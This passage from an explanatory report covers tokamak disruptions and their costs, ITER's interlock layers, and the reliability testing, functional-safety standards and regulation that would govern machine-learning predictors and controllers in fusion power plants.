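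One of the shots that produced droplets, number 84832, had only 2.2 megajoules of heat in its plasma. Artola, Redl and colleagues (2026) simulated it in *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events*, along with a weaker shot that had a tenth as much heat. Their model reproduced the melting in the first shot and the lack of melting in the second. They applied the model to ITER and concluded that its tungsten wall can withstand unmitigated vertical displacement events. An earlier, simpler model had predicted that tungsten would start to melt at about 10 million amperes, well below ITER's full current.

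The new result is encouraging because the model includes how unevenly heat spreads around the ring. But the design of ITER's final wall is unfinished, so Artola and colleagues assumed it would keep the main shape of the old beryllium design. They also sped up the simulated ITER disruption by a factor of 60 to make the calculation manageable.

Disruptions also exert what *Axisymmetric predictions for mitigated and vertically unstable disruptions in ITER* calls "enormous electromagnetic forces" on the surrounding metal. When current crosses a magnetic field at a right angle, the force is

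$$F = BIL$$

where $B$ is the field, $I$ the current and $L$ the length of its path. ITER's main field is 5.3 tesla. If a million amperes of the plasma's current passed through one metre of the vessel, the force would be 5.3 million newtons, about the weight of 540 tonnes.

Runaway electrons may do the worst local damage because they deposit their energy below the surface as well as on it. At JET, a runaway beam left grooves 1 to 2 millimetres deep in one beryllium tile. Ratynskaia and colleagues list more serious accidents elsewhere, with a water leak in the French tokamak Tore Supra and a quench at WEST, in which a magnet suddenly lost its superconductivity.

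In one simulation for ITER, a runaway electron beam released 24 megajoules in a millisecond. The worst-hit wall panel received 1.2 megajoules and melted to a depth of 1.1 millimetres. With 8 millimetres of tungsten armour, the joint between the tungsten and its cooling layer also became hot enough to risk a water leak. Ratynskaia and colleagues warn that ITER might not tolerate even a few such events. However, experiments at JET showed that injecting pure deuterium into a runaway beam can spread its impact so widely that the heating is barely measurable.

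### What disruptions do to the price of electricity

A power plant's construction costs the same whether or not the plant is running, so every stoppage raises the average cost of its electricity. In *The Impact of Disruptions on the Economics of a Tokamak Power Plant*, Maris, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a cost model that groups disruptions by how long the plant takes to restart, and identified the repair steps that would delay a restart. According to Gupta, they found that even moderate disruption rates could make fusion power too expensive to compete.

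A simpler calculation shows why repair time matters so much. If a plant runs for a time $T$ between stoppages, each stoppage lasts $D$, and its yearly costs are fixed, the cost per unit of electricity rises by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{D}{T}$$

ARC, the power plant Commonwealth Fusion Systems plans to build, has a preliminary target of at most one mitigated disruption a day, with a restart within 20 seconds, according to the conference abstract *ARC Disruption Physics and Strategy*. One such disruption a day would raise the cost by 0.02 percent.

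Suppose a plant has one disruption per day of operation, mitigation fails in one disruption out of 100, and each failure takes 30 days to repair. The plant would stop for a month after every 100 days of operation, and its electricity would cost 30 percent more, before counting the cost of repairs. To keep the increase to 1 percent, mitigation could fail in no more than one disruption out of 3,000.

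If ARC meets its restart target, a false alarm would also interrupt output for about 20 seconds and cause some wear. The operators could then tolerate a very cautious disruption predictor. But Eidietis (2021) argues that a commercial reactor cannot accept disruptions or controlled early shutdowns unless it stores enough heat to keep generating while the plasma restarts. If the turbines had to stop each time, false alarms would be far more expensive.

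Average cost also doesn't account for when a plant stops producing power. Takeda, in *The Economic Performance of Fusion Power Plant on Future Deregulated Electricity Market*, argues that average cost may be a poor guide to a plant's value where electricity prices vary. An unexpected stop loses more income when prices are high than when they are low.

### ITER's layers of protection

*Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes ITER's three layers of control and protection. The machine's physical design provides further protection.

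| Layer | Main purpose | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma control system | Run the plasma | Possible, for example to predict disruptions |
| Interlock system | Protect the machine | None described |
| Central safety system | Protect people and contain radioactive material | None described |
| Physical design | Limit damage when the other layers fail | None |

Limits in the control software, like those that PACMAN applies on DIII-D, would be the first check on a learned controller's commands. They can block an excessive voltage or heating power, but they share computers and software with the controller, so a fault there could disable both. ITER's *Architecture* states that the interlock and safety systems are separate from its main control system and act independently.

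ITER's interlock system has slow, fast and hard-wired parts (Brans, 2020, *Advancing the ITER interlock system*). The slow part uses pairs of industrial controllers, so one can take over if the other fails. The fast part uses programmable chips to handle plasma events, which includes triggering disruption mitigation. The hard-wired part discharges the superconducting magnets through direct links between sensors and switches.

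Brans gives a response time of 100 to 300 milliseconds for the fast part, which would be too slow for many disruptions. However, slides published by CERN (2016) set a target of less than 1 millisecond, and the chip in Karkinsky and colleagues' prototype repeats its checks every 0.1 milliseconds. The slides also set a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,100 years.

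An interlock can end a pulse almost at once, but an abrupt stop puts large loads on the machine. For less urgent faults, the interlock therefore gives the control system time to shut the plasma down gently. A fixed table sets the time allowed for each type of fault. If the pulse hasn't ended when that time runs out, the interlock takes over and can discharge the coils and trigger disruption mitigation.

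A new fault can shorten the countdown but never lengthen it. If one fault allows 60 seconds and another, 10 seconds later, allows only 5, the interlock will act 15 seconds after the first fault. The plasma control system stays in charge during the countdown, so a faulty learned controller could waste that time or make the situation worse, but it could not stop the countdown.

How far a wrong output gets depends on the kind of mistake:

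| Wrong output | What could stop it | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A command to exceed a coil's current limit | A software limit, then an interlock | A lost shot |
| Coil currents that are safe separately but strain the machine together | A limit on the combined force, if engineers have set one | Gradual damage, as physicists feared on TCV |
| No warning of a disruption | A detector that reacts once the disruption has begun | Melting from heat that has already escaped |
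| A false disruption alarm | A check against other measurements, if there is time | A needless shutdown and some wear |

A missed disruption is the hardest mistake to contain. Every command may have been within its limits, so an interlock may not trip until the plasma starts to collapse. Triggering mitigation late can still reduce the forces and the remaining heat.

After that, the physical design has to limit the damage. ITER's designers have chosen thicker tungsten, 12 millimetres instead of 8, where they expect the heaviest loads. The temporary wall will have no water channels to leak, although the divertor below it will be water-cooled. The journal article *ARC disruption physics and strategy* (2026) proposes a coil for ARC to reduce the damage from runaway electrons. The sudden change in plasma current during a disruption can drive such a coil, so the coil does not depend on a correct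 prediction.

### When one sensor misleads several layers

Separate computers give little protection if they all rely on the same bad measurement. Suppose a density sensor's reading sticks at 60 percent of the density limit while the controller's target is 70 percent. The controller keeps adding gas, the disruption predictor receives a safe density value, and the reading never crosses the interlock's threshold. The real density can then rise until the plasma disrupts.

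*The upgrade of EAST Safety and Interlock system* (2020) describes an interlock that reads the plasma current and electron density directly, which protects EAST from errors in the control software. The interlock protects against a bad sensor only if it and the control system use different instruments.

Even different instruments can fail together. On MAST, one trigger started the recordings of both the laser that measured density and the detector for light from deuterium. When it fired late, both missed the start of the shot. Gupta reports that the gaps matched in every shot sampled, though the published averages differ slightly, at 15.0 and 14.4 percent of the data. A backup with its own sensor is therefore only partly independent if it shares a trigger, cable or power supply with the main system.

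Shared causes can greatly weaken a second layer. If each of two layers fails with probability $p$, and a fraction $\beta$ of those failures comes from a cause they share, the chance that both fail is roughly

$$P = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2p^2$$

If $p$ is one in 1,000 and the failures have no shared causes, both fail one time in a million. If 5 percent of the failures have a shared cause, both fail about one time in 20,000, or 50 times as often.

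A reconstructed signal cannot replace a separate sensor. A better check would use separate hardware to measure a different physical effect. For density, that could mean comparing the usual laser measurement with Thomson scattering.

### What human operators can do

gHale (2026), in *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*, describes PACMAN as leaving people in charge of the goals while software makes the split-second decisions. People cannot make those decisions themselves. If a vertical displacement grows at 100 per second, a movement of 1 millimetre becomes 15 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, well before a person could press a button.

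People can choose safer targets, set limits and look for problems after a shot. Checks after a shot revealed the strain on TCV's coils. The designers had left this strain out of the reward, so the goals they set did not protect against it.

Time for review is short. Mehta, Abbate and colleagues note in *Towards LLMs as Operational Copilots for Fusion Reactors* that DIII-D can run about four shots an hour, which gives the session leader roughly 15 minutes to manage the team, look at the results and choose settings for the next shot. Eidietis expects a commercial plant to run continuously for at least 18 months, so it might have no such breaks, and its operators would have to spot problems that develop slowly while the plasma was running.

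At ITER, operators will also be able to override the central interlock's decisions with corrective actions, according to Brans. This could correct a wrong response to a fault, but it could also remove protection that the machine needs.

In 2023, Mehta and colleagues deployed an assistant called ChatDIII-D in the online chat system that DIII-D's research team uses. It searched notes from 83,882 shots, gave the most relevant passages to a language model and returned an answer. Neither ChatDIII-D nor ChatCMod, a similar tool for the already closed Alcator C-Mod, could send commands to a tokamak.

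The ChatDIII-D assistant was useful for finding old experiments but could make consequential mistakes. When asked how to reduce the gap between the plasma and the outer wall, it correctly suggested increasing the setting for the plasma's radius. But it treated the change in that setting as equal to the change in the gap, when the gap changes by twice as much if the inner gap stays fixed. An operator who made the same mistake could move the plasma too close to the wall and damage the wall. The answer included the original shot notes, so the operator could check it against them.

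For general questions about running a tokamak, researchers at MIT did not clearly prefer answers that drew on the shot notes. On one question, seven of the ten who responded preferred the language model's answer without the notes. These results are weak evidence about today's assistants, because language models have improved a lot since 2023.

Princeton Engineering's *Leveraging language models for fusion energy research* reports that one of the developers was working with DIII-D's operators to make the tool available to every research group there. The language model that generates comments on WEST's infrared images is another control-room assistant.

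Particle accelerator facilities have gone further than tokamaks in using AI assistants. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) describes an assistant at a working synchrotron, an accelerator that produces intense X-rays. It turns a user's request into a structured procedure for running an experiment, within the facility's safety constraints. A similar assistant at a tokamak could help plan between shots, but its mistakes could affect the hardware more directly than those of a tool that only searches notes.

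### Tampering with sensors, models or software

No published study appears to have tested a deliberate attack on a tokamak's sensors, learned models or control software. The closest research concerns fission. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (2025) considers attackers who falsify sensor readings or interfere with control systems, and warns that monitoring the computer network may not reveal such attacks. It cites Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings.

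A similar attack on a tokamak could mislead both the controller and the operators. Small changes might be enough, since an accidental difference in image processing misled DIII-D's gas controller. An interlock with its own sensors could still stop the plasma if it actually crossed a limit, unless the attacker had also compromised those sensors.

An attacker could instead alter a model's weights or its training data. Engineers can detect a changed weights file by comparing its digital signature with that of the approved version, but this would not help if false data had entered before training. Models that retrain after every shot are more exposed because an attacker could introduce false data gradually, much as a slow fault can lead an adaptive model to classify damage as normal.

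Settings also need protection. If someone changed a deadline in ITER's interlock table from 5 seconds to 5,000, that entry would no longer protect the machine, because the longest planned pulse is 3,000 seconds. Karkinsky and colleagues' design restricts access to the table and keeps two copies of it in error-correcting memory. Messages reporting faults carry sequence numbers and a short checksum, a number calculated from the message to reveal accidental errors in transmission. An attacker who could write messages to the link could calculate a valid checksum, but the link is a dedicated cable, so the attacker would first need physical access or control of a connected device.

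Tampering can also look like an ordinary sensor failure. The interlock can stop the plasma whatever the cause, but operators need to know the cause before they restart it, because replacing a sensor will not help if someone is falsifying its data further along the cable.

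## What would it take to approve machine learning for a fusion power plant?

A regulator could probably license a fusion plant without judging its machine learning, if the designers can show that people stay safe however badly the learned models perform. Trusting a model to protect the machine itself is harder. Engineers would need about 3,000 disruptions without a miss to show by testing alone that a disruption predictor misses fewer than one in 1,000. At one disruption a day, that would take eight years. It is more practical to give the model a job in which its mistakes do limited harm.

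### Who regulates fusion plants

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decided in 2023 to regulate fusion under its rules for byproduct material, which also cover industrial gauges and irradiators, instead of its rules for fission reactors. Its proposed rule, *Regulatory Framework for Fusion Machines* (2026), sets out the details. The comment period ended on 27 May, and the NRC (2026) has told Congress that it will finish the rule by December 2027.

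Many plants will get their licences from a state, because the NRC lets "Agreement States" license radioactive material within their borders. In June, Tennessee became the first state with its own fusion rules (World Nuclear News, *Tennessee becomes first US state to set up fusion regulations*, 2026). On 31 August it announced a licence for Type One Energy (Nuclear Newswire, *Tennessee issues commercial fusion license to Type One Energy*, 2026). The company plans to build a stellarator, which confines plasma with specially shaped external coils and does not need a large plasma current, so the licence sets little precedent for how a regulator would treat disruptions.

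Under the proposed federal rule, an applicant must describe the machine, its radiation safety procedures, staff training, maintenance and the method for tracking radioactive material. The description must cover all interlocks, shielding and radiation monitors. The list does not include plasma control software or machine learning. The NRC's *Consolidated Guidance About Materials Licenses*, a draft guide for applicants, describes interlocks that stop the machine if someone walks into a high-radiation area.

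A licence review could still cover software. The applicant must describe any other system used to control radiation or radioactive material, and the NRC can ask for more information or add conditions to a licence. CRCPD, an association of state radiation regulators, advises reviewers to ask for modelling data, the names of the software used and its assumptions. That advice would presumably apply to a surrogate model used to calculate the consequences of an accident.

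The rule is fairly light because the NRC expects fusion reactions to stop without intervention when something goes wrong. It also expects a credible accident to expose anyone outside the site to less than 10 millisieverts, roughly three years of natural background radiation. If the dose could exceed that level, the applicant needs an emergency plan for the public.

Designers can therefore try to show that doses stay low even if every disruption goes unmitigated, so that the regulator doesn't need to assess the predictor to protect the public. If they instead rely on the predictor to keep disruptions from breaking cooling pipes, its reliability becomes part of the safety argument. Damage that stays inside the machine and lost electricity output mainly concern the owner, lenders and insurers.

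In the United Kingdom, the Energy Act 2023 exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need. The Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators, such as the Environment Agency in England, regulate them. British health and safety law sets goals instead of prescribing technology, so it neither forbids machine learning nor specifies how to approve it. The operator has to show that the risks are as low as reasonably practicable.

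The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act counts a part as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. A learned disruption predictor in a European fusion plant could therefore be high-risk even if it protected only the machine. In *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a UK Atomic Energy Authority presentation, Hume (2024) reads the Act more broadly, as covering any use of AI in critical infrastructure.

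Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must ensure good data, assess what the system can and cannot do, and allow for effective human oversight. For a controller that acts in milliseconds, oversight can only mean setting limits in advance and being able to shut the plant down. The EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists by name, including electricity supply, and the later one to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. The Act exempts AI built and used only for scientific research, so it should not affect most tokamak experiments.

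### How functional safety works

Functional safety is the branch of engineering for systems that must act correctly to prevent harm. Its main international standard is IEC 61508. Engineers in many industries identify a hazard, define a safety function that prevents it, set a limit on how often that function may fail, and collect evidence that it stays within the limit.

For a tokamak, the hazard might be a disruption that melts part of the wall. The safety function is to detect the disruption and trigger mitigation in time. If disruptions occur at a rate $d$ and the function fails with probability $p$ each time, unmitigated disruptions occur at a rate of

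$$h = d\,p$$

If a plant has one disruption a day and its owner can accept one unmitigated disruption in ten years, the probability $p$ that a disruption goes unmitigated must be below about one in 3,650.

IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels. For functions that have to act more than once a year, the levels limit the rate of dangerous failures:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
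|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

The target for ITER's interlock, fewer than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, corresponds to level 3. On a plant with one disruption a day, a predictor that missed one disruption in 1,000 would fail about once every 2.7 years. It would be far better than any predictor tested so far but would still not reach level 1.

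The evidence normally addresses both random and systematic failures. Hardware fails at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar parts. Mistakes in design or software are systematic, so engineers try to prevent them by tracing every requirement to the code that fulfils it and testing that code. In a neural network, no particular piece of code fulfils a given requirement. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), points out that AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave, which makes their hazards hard to analyse.

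Hume suggests treating failures related to uncertainty as a third kind. A network can run on perfect hardware, with no programming errors, and still give a wrong answer because its training data did not determine the right one. The proposed remedies include confidence indicators and separate functions that supervise the network. The UK Atomic Energy Authority's own work on plasma instabilities uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method, to estimate the accuracy of the surrogate models.

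### Why testing alone is not enough

If a predictor misses each disruption with probability $p$, it has a chance of $(1-p)^n$ of catching $n$ independent disruptions in a row. To be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below a target, engineers need enough tests that a predictor exactly at the target would pass them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

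This is called the rule of three, because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly −3.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Disruptions needed, no misses | Disruptions needed, one miss | Time at one a day, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 8 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 82 years |

ITER's target is one disruption in 100 shots, so 3,000 disruptions would take 300,000 shots. Today's predictors would fail the test long before then. The predictor on EXL-50U missed nine of 51 disruptions in live use.

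The tests also have to be independent and resemble the plant's operating conditions. Moments from the same shot are related, so a thousand of them are closer to one test than to a thousand. Fifty disruptions from a single day, all caused by the same faulty gas valve, are little evidence of how the predictor handles a vertical displacement.

The count of test disruptions restarts when engineers retrain the model, because new weights make it a different predictor. If the update is small, they could try to show that it makes little difference by comparing the two versions. The new version can miss no more disruptions than the old one missed plus those on which the two disagree. But showing that they disagree on fewer than one disruption in 1,000 again takes about 3,000 disruptions. These could be recordings from the same machine, provided the developers had not used them to train or adjust the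 new version.

Recordings are less useful for testing a controller, because its commands would have altered the rest of the shot.

Models that keep learning during operation, like the anomaly detector that retrained after every EAST shot, change their weights too often to build up an operating record. Engineers would have to show that every possible update is safe. Adelard thinks this is probably infeasible in most cases and mostly assumes that a model's training ends before it goes into service. For a fusion plant, that would mean accepting some loss of accuracy as the machine ages, or approving each update separately.

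### Matching the technology to the job

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report from two international standards bodies, extends the ideas of IEC 61508 to AI. It classifies a system by its technology and by its use. The technology class depends on how well engineers can develop and review the AI with established methods:

- Class I: existing functional-safety standards are sufficient.
- Class II: existing standards are not sufficient, but engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gaps.
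- Class III: no known set of methods is sufficient.

A small decision tree with fixed thresholds might be in class I, and a large network that retrains itself might be in class III. Most networks in tokamak experiments are somewhere in between, and engineers could disagree about how to classify them.

The usage level describes what the AI does. The tokamak examples here are illustrations, not official classifications:

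| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in a tokamak |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within a safety function | A network that fires the mitigation pellets |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety system but makes no such decisions | A network that checks the interlock's sensors for faults |
| B1, B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, with (B1) or without (B2) automatic decisions | A surrogate used to choose interlock thresholds |
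| C | Outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the plasma disrupts |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Software that sorts old shots for physicists |

Hume advises against combining an advanced technology class with an advanced usage level. For instance, a deep network could control the plasma's shape while a simpler model or a fixed rule triggers the protection. Hume also notes that TR 5469 provides terms and considerations but no rules for achieving a particular integrity level. Following it would therefore not be enough to qualify a neural network for level 2, or even level 1.

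Level C is easy to underestimate. Suppose mitigation fails once in 1,000 disruptions, and a new controller raises the disruption rate from one a month to one a week. The expected time between unmitigated disruptions falls from 83 years to 19, even though the protection system is unchanged.

### What nuclear regulators advise

The closest precedent comes from fission. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sets out joint principles from the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC). The principles are not binding, and ONR does not license fusion plants, but other regulators may well borrow from them.

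The principles sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts. Systems are hardest to justify when a failure would be serious and a person has too little time to check the output. In that case, either the AI must work properly or more robust systems must limit the effects of its failure. The regulators give AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as one example.

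A person would have no time to check a disruption predictor's output. The predictor's failure would have small consequences for the public if an unmitigated disruption cannot release much radioactive material, but it could still mean months of repairs for the plant's owner.

The regulators recommend using the simplest technology that can do the job, with several independent layers of protection around it. Where no standard covers an AI system, they suggest finding out which parts of existing standards still apply and then dealing with the gaps. They also warn about indirect effects. In one example, an AI system recommends less turbine maintenance, so the turbine trips more often and the reactor's protection system has to act more often. The controller that raises the disruption rate creates the same problem.

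Sometimes the benefits clearly outweigh the risk. The regulators give the example of using AI to replace people who handle hazardous material in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves. Hume describes work on a first safety case for an autonomous glovebox. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. In 2023, ONR and an industry research forum funded a regulatory sandbox, in which participants worked through trial applications before anyone sought real approval. Adelard wrote example safety, security and environmental cases for the sandbox to find out which parts were hardest to justify. Fusion regulators could run a similar trial of a disruption predictor on recorded shots before a power plant depends on one.

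Differences between fission and fusion limit how far the advice carries over. A fission reactor's fuel needs cooling even after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive decay keeps producing heat. The NRC does not expect fusion machines to need engineered emergency cooling for this. A fusion plant can therefore tolerate a complete failure of its plasma control software with much less risk to the public.

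Protecting the machine may be harder in a tokamak than in a fission reactor. A fission reactor's protection system can usually wait for a measurement to cross a limit and then insert the control rods, which puts the reactor in a safer state. In a tokamak, the most damaging heat may already have escaped by the time a measurement crosses a simple limit, and an emergency shutdown also puts loads on the machine. The best reason to consider a learned predictor is that the simplest technology may act too late.

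### Simple models that people can inspect

One proposal is to use only models simple enough for engineers to understand completely. The team behind DIII-D's divertor-camera controller made this case for its weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. If the brightness $I_{ij}$ of each pixel could be wrong by up to $\epsilon_{ij}$, the error in the estimated position cannot exceed

$$|\Delta Z| \le \sum_{i,j} |w_{ij}|\,\epsilon_{ij}$$

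Engineers can calculate this limit before the first shot, and it holds for every possible image. Testing a deep network on any number of images gives no such guarantee. But the limit is only as reliable as the assumed $\epsilon_{ij}$, and the DIII-D team did not anticipate the change in image processing that misled its controller.

Linear models are also too simple for some tasks. In certain plasmas, both high and low pressure can make a tearing mode more likely. A linear score based on pressure only rises or only falls as pressure increases, so it cannot flag both extremes as dangerous. A decision tree can flag both and is still readable, so trees and physics-based rules are more promising than linear models for disruption warnings.

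Supporters of deep networks can argue that rejecting a more accurate predictor because it is hard to interpret means accepting more damage. If a readable model catches 90 percent of disruptions and a network catches 95 percent with the same false alarm rate, the network misses half as many. This argument holds only if the network remains more accurate in new conditions. Learned predictors have done worst on new machines with little data, so readable rules are the better choice there, and SPARC's designers plan to start with them.

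### A simple supervisor around a complex model

Another option is to let a deep network control the plasma while a much simpler supervisor monitors it and switches to a backup controller when necessary. Engineers then need strong evidence only for the supervisor and the backup controller.

Testing the network and the supervisor separately could take far fewer tests than testing them together. Suppose the network fails to keep the plasma safe in at most one dangerous situation in 20, and the supervisor fails in at most one in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail in at most one situation in 2,000. By the rule of three, confirming the two figures separately takes about 60 and 300 failure-free tests, while confirming one in 2,000 directly takes about 6,000. This saving depends entirely on the failures being independent, and most of it could disappear if the network and the supervisor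 share a sensor.

The supervisor also has to act while recovery is still possible. If a vertical displacement grows at a rate $\gamma$, the backup controller takes a time $\tau$ to respond, and it can recover the plasma from a displacement of at most $z_{\max}$, then the supervisor must switch before the displacement reaches

$$z_s = z_{\max}\,e^{-\gamma\tau}$$

This example assumes a limit of 5 centimetres and a response time of 10 milliseconds. At the growth rates expected for ITER, 5 to 20 per second, the supervisor can wait to switch until the plasma has moved more than 4 centimetres. At 100 per second, the lower end of the range for DIII-D, it has to switch at 1.8 centimetres. At 400 per second, it has to switch at less than 1 millimetre, a movement that would be hard to tell from measurement error. This kind of supervision may therefore be easier on ITER than on today's smaller machines.

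Tokamaks have already demonstrated parts of the idea. On HL-3 and DIII-D, for example, software limited the commands from learned controllers. Handing over to a backup is less well proven, because disruptions followed the handover in HL-3's first tests. A supervisor that checks only commands also does not protect against a missed disruption.

### Proving limits mathematically

Formal verification aims to prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a given range, including inputs that no test has covered. One simple method calculates the range of possible values at each layer. Consider a tiny network with one input $x$ and one output $u$:

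$$h_1 = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,1-x), \qquad u = 3h_1 + h_2$$

If $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, then $h_1$ is between 0 and 0.2, and $h_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. The output therefore cannot exceed $3 \times 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2$. If the hardware limit is 1.3, this proves that the network's output will stay below the limit for every $x$ in that range.

The true maximum is only 1.0, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ never peak at the same $x$. With a hardware limit of 1.1, the network would be safe but this method could not prove it. More exact methods examine the combinations of active and inactive units separately, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with network size. In 2017, Katz, Barrett and colleagues used a program called Reluplex to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each.

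A simple clamp on the network's output could enforce a voltage limit without any proof. Reachability analysis goes further by combining the network with a model of the plasma and calculating every state the plasma could reach from a range of starting conditions. If the plasma doesn't touch the wall in any of those states, the controller is safe in that model.

The guarantee applies to the real plasma only if the model's error bounds are correct. Engineers may be able to justify such bounds for vertical position, where fairly simple physics works well. Nobody can write down exactly which measurements mean a disruption is coming, so there is no complete statement to prove for disruption prediction. The learned magnet controllers on TCV, DIII-D and HL-3 relied on simulations and experiments, and their developers reported no proofs of this kind. A small controller for vertical position would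 be a sensible first demonstration.

### Keeping learning out of safety functions

The most cautious approach is to use machine learning only to improve performance and to leave every safety function to fixed rules and hardware. This fits the regulators' preference for simple technology and the published descriptions of ITER's interlock and safety systems. It seems clearly right for protecting people, because there is no obvious need for a learned model in shielding, door interlocks or tritium containment.

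A complete ban on machine learning for machine protection could leave the machine exposed to the first burst of heat from a disruption, because a fixed trigger often acts too late to soften it. A compromise is to let the learned predictor trigger mitigation early but not block or delay the fixed trigger. If the predictor misses a disruption, the machine is as well protected as it would be without the predictor, as long as operators do not run closer to the plasma's limits because they trust it.

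This arrangement also changes what engineers have to prove. The fixed trigger must meet the strict reliability target, and engineers can test it with established methods. The predictor only has to prevent more damage than its false alarms cause, and showing that takes far less data. If it caught 270 of 300 disruptions, its long-run detection rate would very probably be between 86 and 93 percent, which is precise enough for an owner to decide whether it was worth using. Engineers would have to measure the false alarm rate just as carefully.
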